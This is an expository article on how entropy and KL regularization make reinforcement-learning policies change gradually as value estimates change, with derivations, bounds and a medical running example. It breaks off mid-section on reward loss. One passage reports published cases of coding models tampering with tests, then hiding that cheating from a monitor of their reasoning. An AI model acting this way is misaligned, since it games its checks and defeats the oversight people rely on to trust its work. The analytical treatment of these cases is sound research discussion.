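# Entropy and KL regularization as a way to make policies vary continuously with value errors

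## Why small value errors can flip a policy, and what regularization changes

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many agents estimate how much each action is worth and take the one with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in one estimate can completely change the agent's behavior. Entropy regularization gives the agent a bonus for choosing somewhat at random, while KL regularization penalizes it for moving away from a given way of behaving, called the reference policy. With either method, the agent spreads its choices over several actions, and the spread shifts gradually as the estimates change.

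### States, actions and values

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook draft (Farahmand, 2025), uses a medical agent as an example. The *state* is the patient's condition as the agent observes it, including temperature and blood pressure. An *action* is a treatment, such as an injection of 10 mg of amoxicillin. The *reward* is a number that measures how desirable the choice was, such as +10 if the infection has subsided a day later. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

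Rewards often arrive late, so an agent has to count future rewards as well as immediate ones. Future rewards are usually discounted: a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away counts as 8.1. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from taking that action and then following a given policy. If that policy is the best possible one, the Q-values satisfy a Bellman equation, in which the value of an action equals its immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the best action in the next state.

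An agent that knew these optimal Q-values could act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in every state, as *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on reinforcement learning explains. This rule is called the *greedy policy*. Real agents only have estimates of the Q-values, which they learn from limited experience, usually with a neural network. The *value error*, ε, is the largest gap between the estimated and true Q-values over all actions.

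### The best value is steady, the best action is not

Suppose the medical agent chooses between two antibiotics, A and B. The true value of A is 1.00 and that of B is 0.99, so with perfect estimates the greedy policy prescribes A to everyone. If each estimate is off by 0.01, so that A is estimated at 0.99 and B at 1.00, the greedy policy prescribes B to everyone. Errors of about one percent have then moved all of the probability from A to B.

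Meanwhile, the highest estimate is still 1.00. In general, the largest number in a list can't change by more than the largest change in any entry. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a mathematical analysis of how policies depend on rewards, gives a short argument that optimal values are similarly stable over many steps. Suppose two reward functions differ by at most ε anywhere, and let D be the largest difference between their optimal Q-values. The immediate reward contributes at most ε to D, and everything from the next state onward contributes at most γD. So D ≤ ε + γD, which gives D ≤ ε/(1−γ). The multiplier 1/(1−γ) can be large (it is 100 when γ = 0.99), but the bound still shrinks to zero along with ε.

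No such bound exists for the best action. The greedy choice can flip as soon as 2ε exceeds the gap between the top two actions, and if they tie exactly, any error can flip it, however small. Xu proves this formally as a discontinuity theorem. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues had already pointed out in 1999, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, that an arbitrarily small change in an estimate can decide whether the agent selects an action, and that these jumps were a key obstacle to proving that value-based learning methods converge. Their remedy was to adjust the policy's probabilities directly, in small steps.

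Measured by true value, the flip does little harm. Each patient loses 0.01, and in a single choice a greedy agent with value error ε can never lose more than 2ε. The trouble comes from effects that the reward leaves out. Drug B may have a side effect that nobody included in the reward, and a hospital that moves every patient to B overnight may run out of it. Xu makes a similar point about language models, where people read the output itself, and two answers that earn nearly the same reward can still be very different to read.

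Flips are also common in practice. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured them in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, using DQN, a type of neural-network agent, as it learned to play Atari video games. A single learning update changed the greedy action in roughly 10% of all states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median guess was 1,000. Even late in training on Pong, when play was close to perfect, each update changed the greedy action in about 5% of states.

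Near-ties between action values explain part of the flipping. An algorithm that widens the gaps by artificially lowering the estimates of inferior actions reduced it substantially. Near-ties don't explain all of it, since replacing the deep network with a linear one also cut the flipping dramatically. The flipping was partly useful because it made the agents try more things, and performance often collapsed when the experimenters removed both the flips and the agents' deliberate random moves. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), studied how unintended changes in the value estimates and in the policy feed into each other and bias later updates.

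### Deriving the regularized policy

A *softmax* or *Boltzmann* policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where α is the *temperature*. For two actions, the probability of A is 1/(1 + exp(−(Q(A) − Q(B))/α)). At α = 0.1, A goes to 52.5% of patients with the correct estimates and 47.5% with the unlucky ones. The ranking of the drugs still reverses, but only five patients in a hundred get a different prescription, whereas under the greedy policy all hundred did.

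The drawback is that this agent gives the slightly worse drug to almost half of its patients even when its estimates are perfect. If a third drug worth only 0.50 were also available, about 0.35% of patients would get it.

The exponential may look arbitrary, but it is the exact solution of a simple problem, and stating the problem takes two definitions. The *entropy* of a policy π measures how spread out its choices are:

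H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a)

The sum is over actions, and the logarithm is natural, so entropy is measured in nats. Entropy is zero for a policy that always picks the same action and reaches its maximum, log n, for one that picks evenly among n actions.

The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy:

KL(π‖ref) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ref(a))

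Lambert's *Lecture 10*, part of a 2026 course on training language models, describes how to estimate the KL divergence by drawing samples from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to them. Suppose the reference is the current practice of the hospital's doctors, who prescribe A to 90% of patients and B to 10%. A policy of always prescribing A has a KL divergence of log(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, while a policy of always prescribing B has one of log(1/0.1), about 2.30 nats. The divergence is large when a policy puts a lot of probability where the reference puts little, and it is infinite if the policy uses an action that the reference never takes. It is never negative, because log x ≤ x − 1 for every positive x, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

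The KL-regularized agent maximizes expected value minus the penalty:

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α·KL(π‖ref)

An appendix to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in three steps. Add a term λ(Σ π(a) − 1), the standard device (a Lagrange multiplier) for making the probabilities sum to one. Then differentiate with respect to each π(a) and set the result to zero:

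Q(a) − α[log(π(a)/ref(a)) + 1] + λ = 0

Next, solve for the logarithm, collecting everything that is the same for all actions into a constant c:

log π(a) = log ref(a) + Q(a)/α + c

Finally, exponentiate both sides, and fix the constant so that the probabilities sum to one. Writing opt for the solution,

opt(a) = ref(a)·exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ ref(b)·exp(Q(b)/α)

The exponential appears because the penalty contains a logarithm, and solving for the probability undoes it. Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(Q/α), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

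Setting a derivative to zero only locates a candidate. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same answer without calculus, and the route proves that the candidate is the maximum. Taking logarithms in the formula for opt and rearranging gives Q(a) = α log(opt(a)/ref(a)) + α log Z. Put that into the objective, and the reference cancels:

Σ π(a)Q(a) − α·KL(π‖ref) = α log Z − α·KL(π‖opt)

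On the right-hand side, only the last term depends on π. It can't raise the objective, since KL is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals opt. So opt is the only best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by exactly α times its KL divergence from opt. The greedy policy jumps at a tie because several actions are equally good there and a tie-breaking rule has to pick one, whereas the regularized problem never has two policies tied for best.

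With the doctors as the reference and α = 0.1, the agent prescribes A to 90.9% of patients when its estimates are correct and to 89.1% when they are off. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B shows why the change is so small:

opt(A)/opt(B) = [ref(A)/ref(B)] · exp((Q(A) − Q(B))/α)

The reference policy sets the starting odds at 9 to 1. The value estimates affect the odds only through their difference divided by α, so here they multiply the odds by 1.105 when they are right and by 0.905 when they are wrong.

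Problems with many steps have the same structure. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the solution. In the Bellman equation, a "soft" maximum, V(s) = α log Σ ref(a|s)·exp(Q(s,a)/α), replaces the value of the best next action, and the policy in each state s is ref(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). For a task with a fixed number of steps, *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) defines these values backward from the last step. The Q-values in these equations already subtract the penalties expected at later steps. Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, prove that here too exactly one policy is optimal at any positive temperature.

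### Entropy regularization has a reference policy too

An entropy bonus seems to involve no reference policy at all. The agent maximizes Σ π(a)Q(a) + α·H(π), and nothing else appears in the objective. But take as reference the uniform policy, which gives each of n actions probability 1/n. Then

KL(π‖uniform) = Σ π(a) log(n·π(a)) = log n − H(π)

Penalizing KL divergence from a uniform reference is therefore the same as rewarding entropy, apart from the constant α log n, which doesn't depend on the policy. *Soft Fitted Q-Iteration without Bellman Completeness* (2025) and Dymetman both treat entropy regularization as this special case of KL regularization. When the reference is uniform, tilting it by reward gives the softmax policy.

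A uniform policy depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose the hospital's catalog lists drug B under two brand names. The uniform policy over catalog entries then prescribes B two times out of three. At α = 0.1, with exact value estimates, the share of patients who get A falls from 52.5% to 35.6%, although neither drug has changed. An entropy bonus keeps the agent close to the uniform policy over its listed actions, so whoever defines the action set also chooses that reference policy.

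### Turning the temperature down and up

The temperature decides how much of the greedy policy's jumpiness survives. For the two antibiotics with a uniform reference:

| Temperature α | Share of A, correct estimates | Share of A, estimates off by 0.01 | Probability that moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.2% | 49.8% | 0.5 points |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 5.0 points |
| 0.01 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 46.2 points |
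| 0.001 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 99.99 points |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

At α = 0.001 the policy is still mathematically continuous, but this does little to protect the patients, because even small value errors can be large relative to α and change the policy sharply.

As α grows, exp(Q/α) approaches 1 for every action and the policy approaches the reference, whatever the estimates are. As α shrinks toward zero, the policy approaches the greedy one. Gao and Pavel (2017) describe both limits in *On the Properties of the Softmax Function* for the case where the reference is uniform. They also note that the best achievable value with an entropy bonus, α log Σ exp(Q(a)/α), lies between the true maximum and the maximum plus α log n, so it converges to the true maximum as α approaches zero.

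If several actions tie for best in a single choice, the regularized policy's limit as the temperature goes to zero divides the probability among them in proportion to the reference policy. For problems with many steps and finitely many states and actions, Jhaveri and colleagues show that the limit is the optimal policy with the smallest average KL divergence from the reference, provided that at least one optimal policy has a finite average divergence.

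The other qualification is that an action with probability zero under the reference policy keeps probability zero at any temperature, however low, because the regularized policy multiplies the reference probability by an exponential. In an extreme case from Jhaveri and colleagues, an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns a reward of 1 only for picking exactly 1/2. A uniform reference gives any single point probability zero, so the regularized agent earns 0 at every temperature, while an unregularized agent can earn 1.

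### Where the idea comes from

Ludwig Boltzmann used the exponential formula in 1868 to describe how physical systems are distributed over states of different energy, and the word "temperature" comes from that use. Gao and Pavel trace the formula's use as a choice rule to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, whose work on the subject dates from 1959, and credit the name "softmax" to John Bridle, who introduced it in machine learning around 1990.

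Researchers later developed KL-penalized control more than once. In Dymetman's account, Bert Kappen (2005) and Emanuel Todorov (2007) independently found control problems whose optimal policy takes the exponential form; Todorov's included a KL penalty on the controller. Brian Ziebart derived the entropy version in 2010, and Tuomas Haarnoja and colleagues extended it to deep neural networks in 2018 with the soft actor-critic algorithm. Researchers who fine-tuned language models then largely rediscovered the same results independently. Lambert dates KL control of text-generating models to work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues in 2017. The KL penalty became a standard part of training on human feedback, though several of the newest training recipes omit it.

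Three questions remain about policies of this form. How much does continuity help once errors compound over many steps and α has to be small enough for the agent to be useful? How much reward does the agent lose by knowingly taking inferior actions some of the time? What happens when the reference policy is bad? *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) introduces the reference as a "known (reliable)" policy, but its derivation never uses that reliability. If the doctors give a harmful drug to 30% of their patients, and the reward omits the harm so that every drug looks equally good, then the best regularized policy also gives it to 30% of patients.

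## Proofs that regularized policies change gradually

When the estimates for both antibiotics were off by 0.01, the softmax policy at temperature α = 0.1 moved 5.0 percentage points of probability from one drug to the other. A short proof shows that errors of this size can't move more than 5.0 points at the same temperature, for any number of drugs and any reference policy.

### How much probability can move in one decision

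The proof measures change by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. If one policy prescribes A to 52.5% of patients and another prescribes it to 47.5%, the distance is 0.05. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the policies based on the estimates and on the true values are at most ε/(2α) apart.

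The odds that the agent chooses from a given group of actions, such as all the drugs that contain penicillin, are the sum of ref(a)·exp(Q(a)/α) over the group, divided by the same sum over all the other actions. An error of at most ε in each Q(a) multiplies each term by a factor between exp(−ε/α) and exp(ε/α). In the worst case, the top sum grows by a factor of exp(ε/α) and the bottom sum shrinks by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds changes by at most 2ε/α. The logistic function converts log-odds to a probability p, and its slope, p(1 − p), is at most 1/4. The group's probability therefore changes by at most (1/4)·(2ε/α) = ε/(2α).

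For the antibiotics, the bound is ε/(2α) = 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and the actual change was 4.996 points. The two are close because each drug had about half of the probability, where the logistic curve is steepest. With the doctors as the reference, A had about 90%, where the slope is only 0.09, and the probabilities changed by 1.8 points. Using the curve itself instead of its steepest slope gives a slightly tighter bound, tanh(ε/(2α)), which never exceeds 1. The two antibiotics with a uniform reference reach this bound exactly at every temperature.

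Gao and Pavel describe a property of softmax that helps explain why only the ratio of ε to α matters. If an agent adds independent noise from a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution to each estimate and then chooses the action with the highest total, it picks each action with exactly its softmax probability. The noise grows in proportion to α, and at α = 0.1 its standard deviation is about 0.13. An error of 0.01 changes the chosen action only when the highest noisy totals were already very close.

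### Which Lipschitz constant applies

A function is *Lipschitz continuous* if its output changes by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. That multiple is the Lipschitz constant, and its value depends on how one measures the size of a change.

In 2017 Gao and Pavel proved that softmax has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/α when changes in the values and the policy are both measured by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. Many later papers relied on this bound. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, lowered it to 1/(2α) and proved that no smaller constant works. Nair's result holds for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, including Euclidean length (p = 2), the sum of absolute changes (p = 1) and the largest single change (p = ∞), as long as the same norm is used for the values and the policy.

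In the antibiotic example, the two errors have a Euclidean length of 0.0141. The older constant limits the length of the policy change to 0.141, and Nair's constant limits it to 0.0707, which matches the actual change to three digits. For p = 1 and p = ∞, softmax reaches Nair's constant when one action has half the probability and the others share the rest equally. For the norms in between, with more than two actions, softmax only gets arbitrarily close to the constant, as the combined probability of two actions approaches 1.

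A bound that uses the same norm on both sides can be too loose to be useful when there are many actions. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 drugs and misjudges each by 0.01. The errors add up to 10, so at α = 0.1 Nair's constant for p = 1 limits the sum of the absolute changes in probability to 50, although that sum can never exceed 2. It is more useful to bound this sum using the largest value error. Xu proves that the constant for this pair of norms is 1/α. Total variation distance is half the sum, so it is again at most ε/(2α), regardless of the number of drugs. Xu's proof uses derivatives to show that the errors that change the policy most raise the estimates of one group of actions and lower all the others. Their effect is proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is now the group's probability.

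### Why rare disasters need a different bound

Even when the total variation distance between two policies is small, one can be much more likely than the other to take a disastrous action. Suppose that with correct values the agent would give a usually fatal combination of drugs to one patient in a million. At a distance of 0.05, that rate could rise to about 5%, which is 50,000 times as many patients.

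A bound on ratios rules this out. The regularized policy is π(a) = ref(a)·exp(Q(a)/α)/Z. Errors of at most ε change the numerator by a factor between exp(−ε/α) and exp(ε/α). Z is a sum of terms of the same kind, so it changes by a factor in the same range. *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* (2026) uses this step for a continuous range of actions, where Z is an integral, and takes logarithms to show that α log Z can't move by more than the largest error. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) Dividing one factor by the other gives

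exp(−2ε/α) ≤ π_estimated(a)/π_true(a) ≤ exp(2ε/α)

The reference policy cancels out of the ratio, so the bound is the same for any reference. With ε = 0.01 and α = 0.1, the factor is exp(0.2), or about 1.22, so a one-in-a-million action can become at most a 1.22-in-a-million action. The increase can come very close to this limit if the agent overrates the rare action by 0.01 and underrates every other action by 0.01. The bound also limits decreases. If calling a specialist is rare but vital, the agent will still do it at least about 82% as often as it should.

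At α = 0.001, the same errors give a factor of exp(20), about 485 million. A bound this loose is useless, since it allows the one-in-a-million action to reach a probability of 99.8%. Both bounds also compare the agent's policy only with the one that correct value estimates would produce. If the reward leaves out the harm, staying close to that policy may be bad.

Computer scientists use the same property to protect personal data. A randomized procedure is *differentially private* if changing one person's record changes the probability of any output by at most a small fixed factor. A standard tool for this, the exponential mechanism, picks each output with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, just as a softmax policy does. *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (2025) shows that an action sampled from a KL-regularized policy is already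 private because of the randomness the penalty introduces.

If one patient's record can shift any estimate by at most 0.0001, then at α = 0.1 it can change the probability of any given prescription by a factor of at most 1.002. Someone who sees one prescription therefore learns almost nothing about that patient. These factors multiply as the observer sees more prescriptions, so the probability of a particular series of 1,000 can change by a factor of at most 7.4.

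### Many steps: *The Policy Cliff*

When an agent makes a series of decisions, errors in the reward cause errors in the Q-values, and Xu studies how these errors then affect the policy. The optimal Q-values are stable, since a reward error of ε changes them by at most ε/(1−γ). To show that the greedy policy is unstable, Xu has to find a tiny change in reward that flips the best action. This is awkward to do directly, because changing the reward in one state also changes the Q-values of every state that leads to it.

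Xu gets around this by working backward. Take a reward function under which actions A and B tie for best in some state, and suppose the agent chooses A. Now raise the Q-value of B in that state by a tiny amount δ, without raising any of the actions it was tied with. Then find the reward that would produce these new Q-values, by rearranging the Bellman equation:

R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ·(expected value of the best action in the next state)

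The Bellman equation has only one solution for each reward function, so the altered Q-values are the optimal ones for this reward. The new reward differs from the old one by at most (1+γ)δ, which is less than 2δ. Yet B is now the only best action, so the agent has to switch to it however small δ is.

An agent that divides its choices evenly among tied actions still has this problem. If m actions tie, the same construction moves (m−1)/m of the probability, which is half for two actions and 90% for ten.

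Xu also proves that the greedy policy is continuous wherever each state has a single best action and keeps a single best action under all nearby rewards. A second result shows that a slight change in reward can suddenly remove an action from the set of best actions but can't add one that was clearly worse. The discontinuities therefore occur at ties, where a state has more than one best action. Xu argues that ties are common in language models because several continuations of a sentence can be equally good. A pass/fail reward makes ties even more common, since every line of reasoning that ends in the right answer gets the same score.

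With an entropy bonus, one round of updating the Q-values uses the soft maximum, α log Σ exp(Q/α):

T(Q)(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ·(expected soft maximum in the next state)

The soft maximum never changes by more than the largest change in its input Q-values, for the same reason that α log Z didn't. So if two sets of Q-values differ by at most D, they differ by at most γD after one round. A map that shrinks distances like this is a *contraction*, and repeating it leads to the same solution from any starting point.

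The argument that bounded the ordinary optimal Q-values therefore carries over, and a reward error of ε moves these Q-values by at most ε/(1−γ) too. Using this as the value error in the single-decision bound gives Xu's theorem. In every state,

total variation distance ≤ ε/(2α(1−γ))

Xu states the theorem for entropy regularization, but the same argument works for a KL penalty with any fixed reference policy, because weighting the terms inside the soft maximum by ref(a) changes none of the steps. Xu also allows the agent to combine several reward models, such as one for safety and one for helpfulness, using weights that depend on the state. Then ε is the largest error in any of the reward models. Xu notes that the proof would no longer hold if the weights changed along with the rewards.

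The guarantee can be weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the multiplier 1/(2α(1−γ)) is 500. A reward error of 0.0001 can then move up to 5 percentage points of probability. At an error of 0.002 the bound reaches 1, the maximum total variation distance, so it rules nothing out. Even the sharper tanh version allows a change of 76 points. The ratio bound is more informative here. For the same error, its factor exp(2ε/(α(1−γ))) is exp(4), or about 55. The probabilities of common actions may change greatly, but an action with probability one in a million stays below 55 in a million.

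The bound is weak partly because Q-values can be much larger than single rewards. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Q-values can reach 100 when γ = 0.99, so α = 0.1 is a much lower temperature relative to the values than it was for a single prescription. A temperature of 2 would bring the bound for an error of 0.002 back to 5 points, but it would also reduce reward by an amount calculated in the next section. The bound is also pessimistic because it covers the case where the agent overrates every reward that follows one action and underrates every reward that follows another. If the errors were independent from one step to the next, they would mostly cancel, and along a fixed path they would typically add up to about 7ε instead of 100ε.

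### Have trained models fallen off cliffs?

Xu looks for the same instability in large models. In the main experiment, Xu trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a 72-billion-parameter model that handles images as well as text. The training prompts fell into three classes (safety, human values and general), each with its own reward model. The second version differed from the first only in its slightly modified safety reward model. The third used the original reward models but left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal. Both changes led to large differences on safety and human-value tests that were unlike the training data.

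It is hard to say whether these were cliffs. Xu doesn't report how much the modification changed the rewards, so we can't compare the result with the theorem. Xu also trained only one model per condition and acknowledges that results in this kind of training commonly vary from run to run. All three runs included a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. As a rough guide, we can treat a whole answer as a single action and the coefficient as α, although the training method also rescales the rewards. A reward error of 0.002 is then already large enough for the single-decision bound to allow any change in the policy. A smooth but very steep policy could have produced the same results as a true cliff, and no run used a stronger penalty to tell them apart.

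Xu also interprets published cases of reward hacking as examples of the theory. OpenAI researchers trained o3-mini models on coding tasks with a grader that only checked whether the code passed its tests. The models learned to tamper with the tests, and the rate of attempted cheating rose to nearly 80%. In a follow-up, Bowen Baker and colleagues added a penalty whenever a monitor spotted cheating in the model's written reasoning. The model kept cheating, but its reasoning looked innocent and the monitor almost never caught it. Xu presents this as the kind of abrupt jump the theorem predicts.

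The theorem is about arbitrarily small changes in reward, but a penalty meant to stop a model from cheating is hardly small. Xu concedes that the penalty's size is unknown and may have been significant. Any agent, even one with a continuous policy, changes its behavior when the reward changes a lot.

The same problem affects another of Xu's cases, in which Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to keep its reasoning to a requested length. Xu describes the length penalty as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers, but the penalty was 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of a word) above or below the requested length. An answer that missed by 1,000 tokens therefore lost 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for being correct.

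Other cases don't depend on instability. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on reasoning, and its accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that obeyed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The reward was based on correct answers, not on following instructions. A separate theorem by Xu shows that a policy can be optimal for an incomplete reward and still fall short on the full one, which could plausibly explain this result without a jump.

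These cases are therefore reinterpretations, not tests of the continuity claim. A test would change the reward by known amounts in small steps, repeat each run several times at several temperatures, and measure how far the policy moved. Xu acknowledges in the appendix that the work includes no systematic test of this kind. The proofs don't depend on one, but it would show how often real training comes near a cliff.

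### How small changes add up

Xu's bound applies to each state separately, but a treatment may take many steps, and two agents that almost agree at every step can still end up treating a patient very differently. Suppose their policies are at most δ apart in every state. Suppose also that they treat identical patients who respond identically to the same drugs, and that the agents' random choices are matched so that they agree as often as possible. If they have agreed so far, they choose differently at the next step with probability at most δ. The probability that they have chosen differently by step T is therefore at most 1 − (1−δ)^T, which is never more than Tδ. With δ = 0.05, this limit is 64% after 20 steps and 99.4% after 100.

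*Global linear convergence of entropy-regularized softmax policy gradient beyond tabular MDPs* (2026) gives a version with discounting, which bounds changes in the *occupancy measure*, the share of discounted time that the agent spends in each state. When the policy's parameters change, the occupancy measure changes by at most 2γ/(1−γ) times as much. The 2 comes from the parameters' effect on the policy, and γ/(1−γ), which is 99 at γ = 0.99, comes from accumulation over time. Combined with Xu's bound at α = 0.1, this gives no guarantee about the occupancy measure once the reward error exceeds roughly 0.00002.

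Ratios multiply across steps, so if value errors can change each action's probability by a factor of 1.22, they can change the probability of a 100-step sequence by a factor of 1.22^100, or about exp(20). This is the same factor as for a single decision at α = 0.001, and it is too large to be useful.

There is an important exception, and it covers language models. When a model writes a token, the next state is simply the text so far plus that token, with no chance involved. If there is also no discounting, Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the soft value V of the next state. The policy at each step is ref(a|s)·exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α). Multiply these probabilities along a whole answer, and every V after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. They all cancel, which leaves

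probability of the answer = ref(answer)·exp((total reward − V(start))/α)

The exact optimum treats the whole answer as one action. If a grader scores finished answers with an error of at most 0.01, then at α = 0.1 the probability of any complete answer changes by a factor of at most 1.22, regardless of its length. This bound applies to errors in the final score. If a model relies on learned estimates of how promising each next token is, those estimates have errors at every step, and these can still multiply.

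### When the Q-values themselves can jump

The proofs for many steps all use the soft maximum as the value of the next state. Asadi and Littman (2017), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, show that learning can become unstable when this value is instead the average Q-value under the softmax policy, Σ π(a)Q(a), which they call the Boltzmann operator. The average may look like the more natural choice because it is the reward the agent expects from following its own policy.

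Averaging values under a softmax policy can amplify errors. Suppose two drugs are worth 1.00 and 0.80, with α = 0.1. The average value under the policy is 0.976. If the estimates change by 0.01 each, to 1.01 and 0.79, the average rises by 0.0119, which is more than either estimate moved. It rises both because the better drug's estimated value is higher and because the agent chooses that drug more often. A discount factor of 0.99 reduces the change only to 0.0118, still larger than 0.01, so errors can grow from one update to the next and the map is no longer a contraction.

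The soft maximum rises by only 0.0078 in the same example. It equals the average value plus α times the policy's entropy, and the entropy falls as the agent becomes more decisive, which offsets part of the gain in average value. Gao and Pavel prove that the slopes of the soft maximum with respect to the Q-values are the softmax probabilities. These are positive and add up to one, so in every case the soft maximum changes by no more than the largest change in any Q-value.

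Without a contraction, the equations for the Q-values can have more than one solution. Asadi and Littman constructed what they believe is the first published example, a problem with two states, two actions and γ = 0.98. For a range of temperatures, it has two different sets of Q-values, each consistent with the softmax policy it produces. They then ran SARSA, a learning algorithm that moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next action taken. At a temperature of α ≈ 0.06, the estimates never converged and kept moving back and forth between the two solutions. So the policy can still jump at a positive temperature, because the Q-values can jump between solutions even though the softmax formula is continuous.

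This seems uncommon. In 200 randomly generated problems, the Boltzmann operator had several solutions in 3, and the calculation failed to finish within 1,000 rounds in 8. SARSA with an ordinary softmax policy did well on a simulated taxi task.

Asadi and Littman's remedy is the *mellowmax* operator, α log((1/n) Σ exp(Q(a)/α)), which is the soft maximum for a uniform reference policy. Its output never changes by more than the largest change in its inputs, so with discounting the value update is a contraction and has a single solution. With mellowmax, the algorithm always finished on the 200 random problems, and none had a second solution. To make the agent's actions match these values, they use a softmax policy with a separate temperature for each state, chosen so that the average Q-value equals the mellowmax. The taxi agent did no worse with this policy than with an ordinary softmax policy.

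The distinction matters in practice because "entropy regularization" refers to two different methods. Tang and Agrawal (2018), in *Implicit Policy for Reinforcement Learning*, explain that many common training algorithms raise the policy's entropy in the states it currently visits, without considering how the current action affects later entropy bonuses. The best policies under this method come from solutions for the Boltzmann operator. If the objective includes all future entropy, the best policies come from solutions for mellowmax, and Xu's theorem applies. Tang and Agrawal also prove that the simpler method maximizes a lower bound on the full objective, provided that each new policy stays close in KL divergence to the previous one.

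### What the proofs assume

In all of these bounds, ε is the largest error anywhere. A small ε is hard to guarantee for a language model, which can produce far more answers than anyone could check. One greatly overrated answer makes ε large even if the average error is tiny, and some kinds of error have no useful upper limit, as discussed in a later section.

The proofs also compare exact optima, whereas a real agent is a network that training has brought more or less close to one. Xu points out that random sampling during training constantly disturbs the policy, and that the theory doesn't model this. Part of this gap is easy to close. If every round of updating the Q-values is off by up to e, the effect is the same as a reward error of e, and the bound becomes e/(2α(1−γ)). *Unifying Value Iteration, Advantage Learning, and Dynamic Policy Programming* (Kozuno, Uchibe and Doya, 2017) analyzes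 a family of methods, some of which use the agent's previous policy as the reference. With that reference, errors from different rounds can cancel before they affect the performance guarantee, but each error also fades more slowly. By the paper's formula, with γ = 0.99, a single early error still has about 10% of its original weight after 1,000 rounds, compared with 0.004% for ordinary soft updating.

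For a single decision, or a whole answer treated as one, Dymetman's identity also limits how far a nearly optimal policy can be from the exact optimum. If the policy's regularized objective is η below the best possible, its KL divergence from the optimum is η/α. Pinsker's inequality then bounds the total variation distance by √(η/(2α)). At α = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.001, the probability of any action can differ from its optimal value by at most about 7 percentage points. Greedy agents have no such guarantee, since a policy that falls short by only 0.01 could prescribe drug B to everyone.

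The ratio bound doesn't carry over to a trained network that only approximates the exact optimum. Suppose the exact optimum takes a disastrous action once in a million times and the network takes it once in a thousand, which is 1,000 times as often. The KL divergence between them can be as small as 0.006 nats, which at α = 0.1 lowers the network's objective by only 0.0006. Training could easily leave a shortfall that small.

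## Proofs of what gradual change costs in reward

A regularized policy changes gradually because it gives some probability to inferior actions, so it earns less than the greedy policy when the value estimates are right. Xu describes this as trading some optimality for stability, and other proofs show how large the loss can be.

### An upper limit on the loss

For a single decision, the limit comes from comparing two policies. Let a* be the best action, and let opt be the policy that maximizes Σ π(a)Q(a) − α·KL(π‖ref). The policy that always takes a* has value Q(a*) and a KL divergence of log(1/ref(a*)) from the reference. It can't score higher than opt, so

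Σ opt(a)Q(a) − α·KL(opt‖ref) ≥ Q(a*) − α·log(1/ref(a*))

KL divergence is never negative, so dropping it from the left side can only make that side larger. Rearranging gives

lost reward = Q(a*) − Σ opt(a)Q(a) ≤ α·log(1/ref(a*))

With n actions and a uniform reference, the limit is α log n, which is 0.069 for the two antibiotics at α = 0.1. If the reference is instead the doctors, who prescribe A to 90% of patients, the limit is 0.011 at the same α. The limit grows as the best action becomes rarer under the reference, reaching 4.6α when that action's probability is 1% and 13.8α when it is one in a million.

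Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, make the same comparison for many steps, with the optimal policy in place of a*. In terms of ordinary discounted reward, their result is

lost reward ≤ α·K/(1−γ)

K is the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the reference policy, averaged over the states the optimal policy visits. With a uniform reference over n actions, K is at most log n. For two actions and γ = 0.99, the loss in reward is then at most 69α. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and α = 0.1, the agent loses at most 6.9 out of a possible 100.

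With a reward error of 0.002, holding the change in policy to 5 percentage points required a temperature of α = 2. At that temperature the limit on lost reward is 139, which is more than the total reward available, so the limit is uninformative. The actual loss can also be large. Suppose that at every step the agent chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, and that its choice has no effect on later steps. At α = 2 it takes the better action only 62% of the time and collects 62 out of a possible 100, whereas at α = 0.1 it loses less than 0.005.

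### The loss with two actions

When there are two actions with a value gap of Δ and a uniform reference, the softmax policy takes the worse action with probability 1/(1 + exp(Δ/α)) and loses Δ each time:

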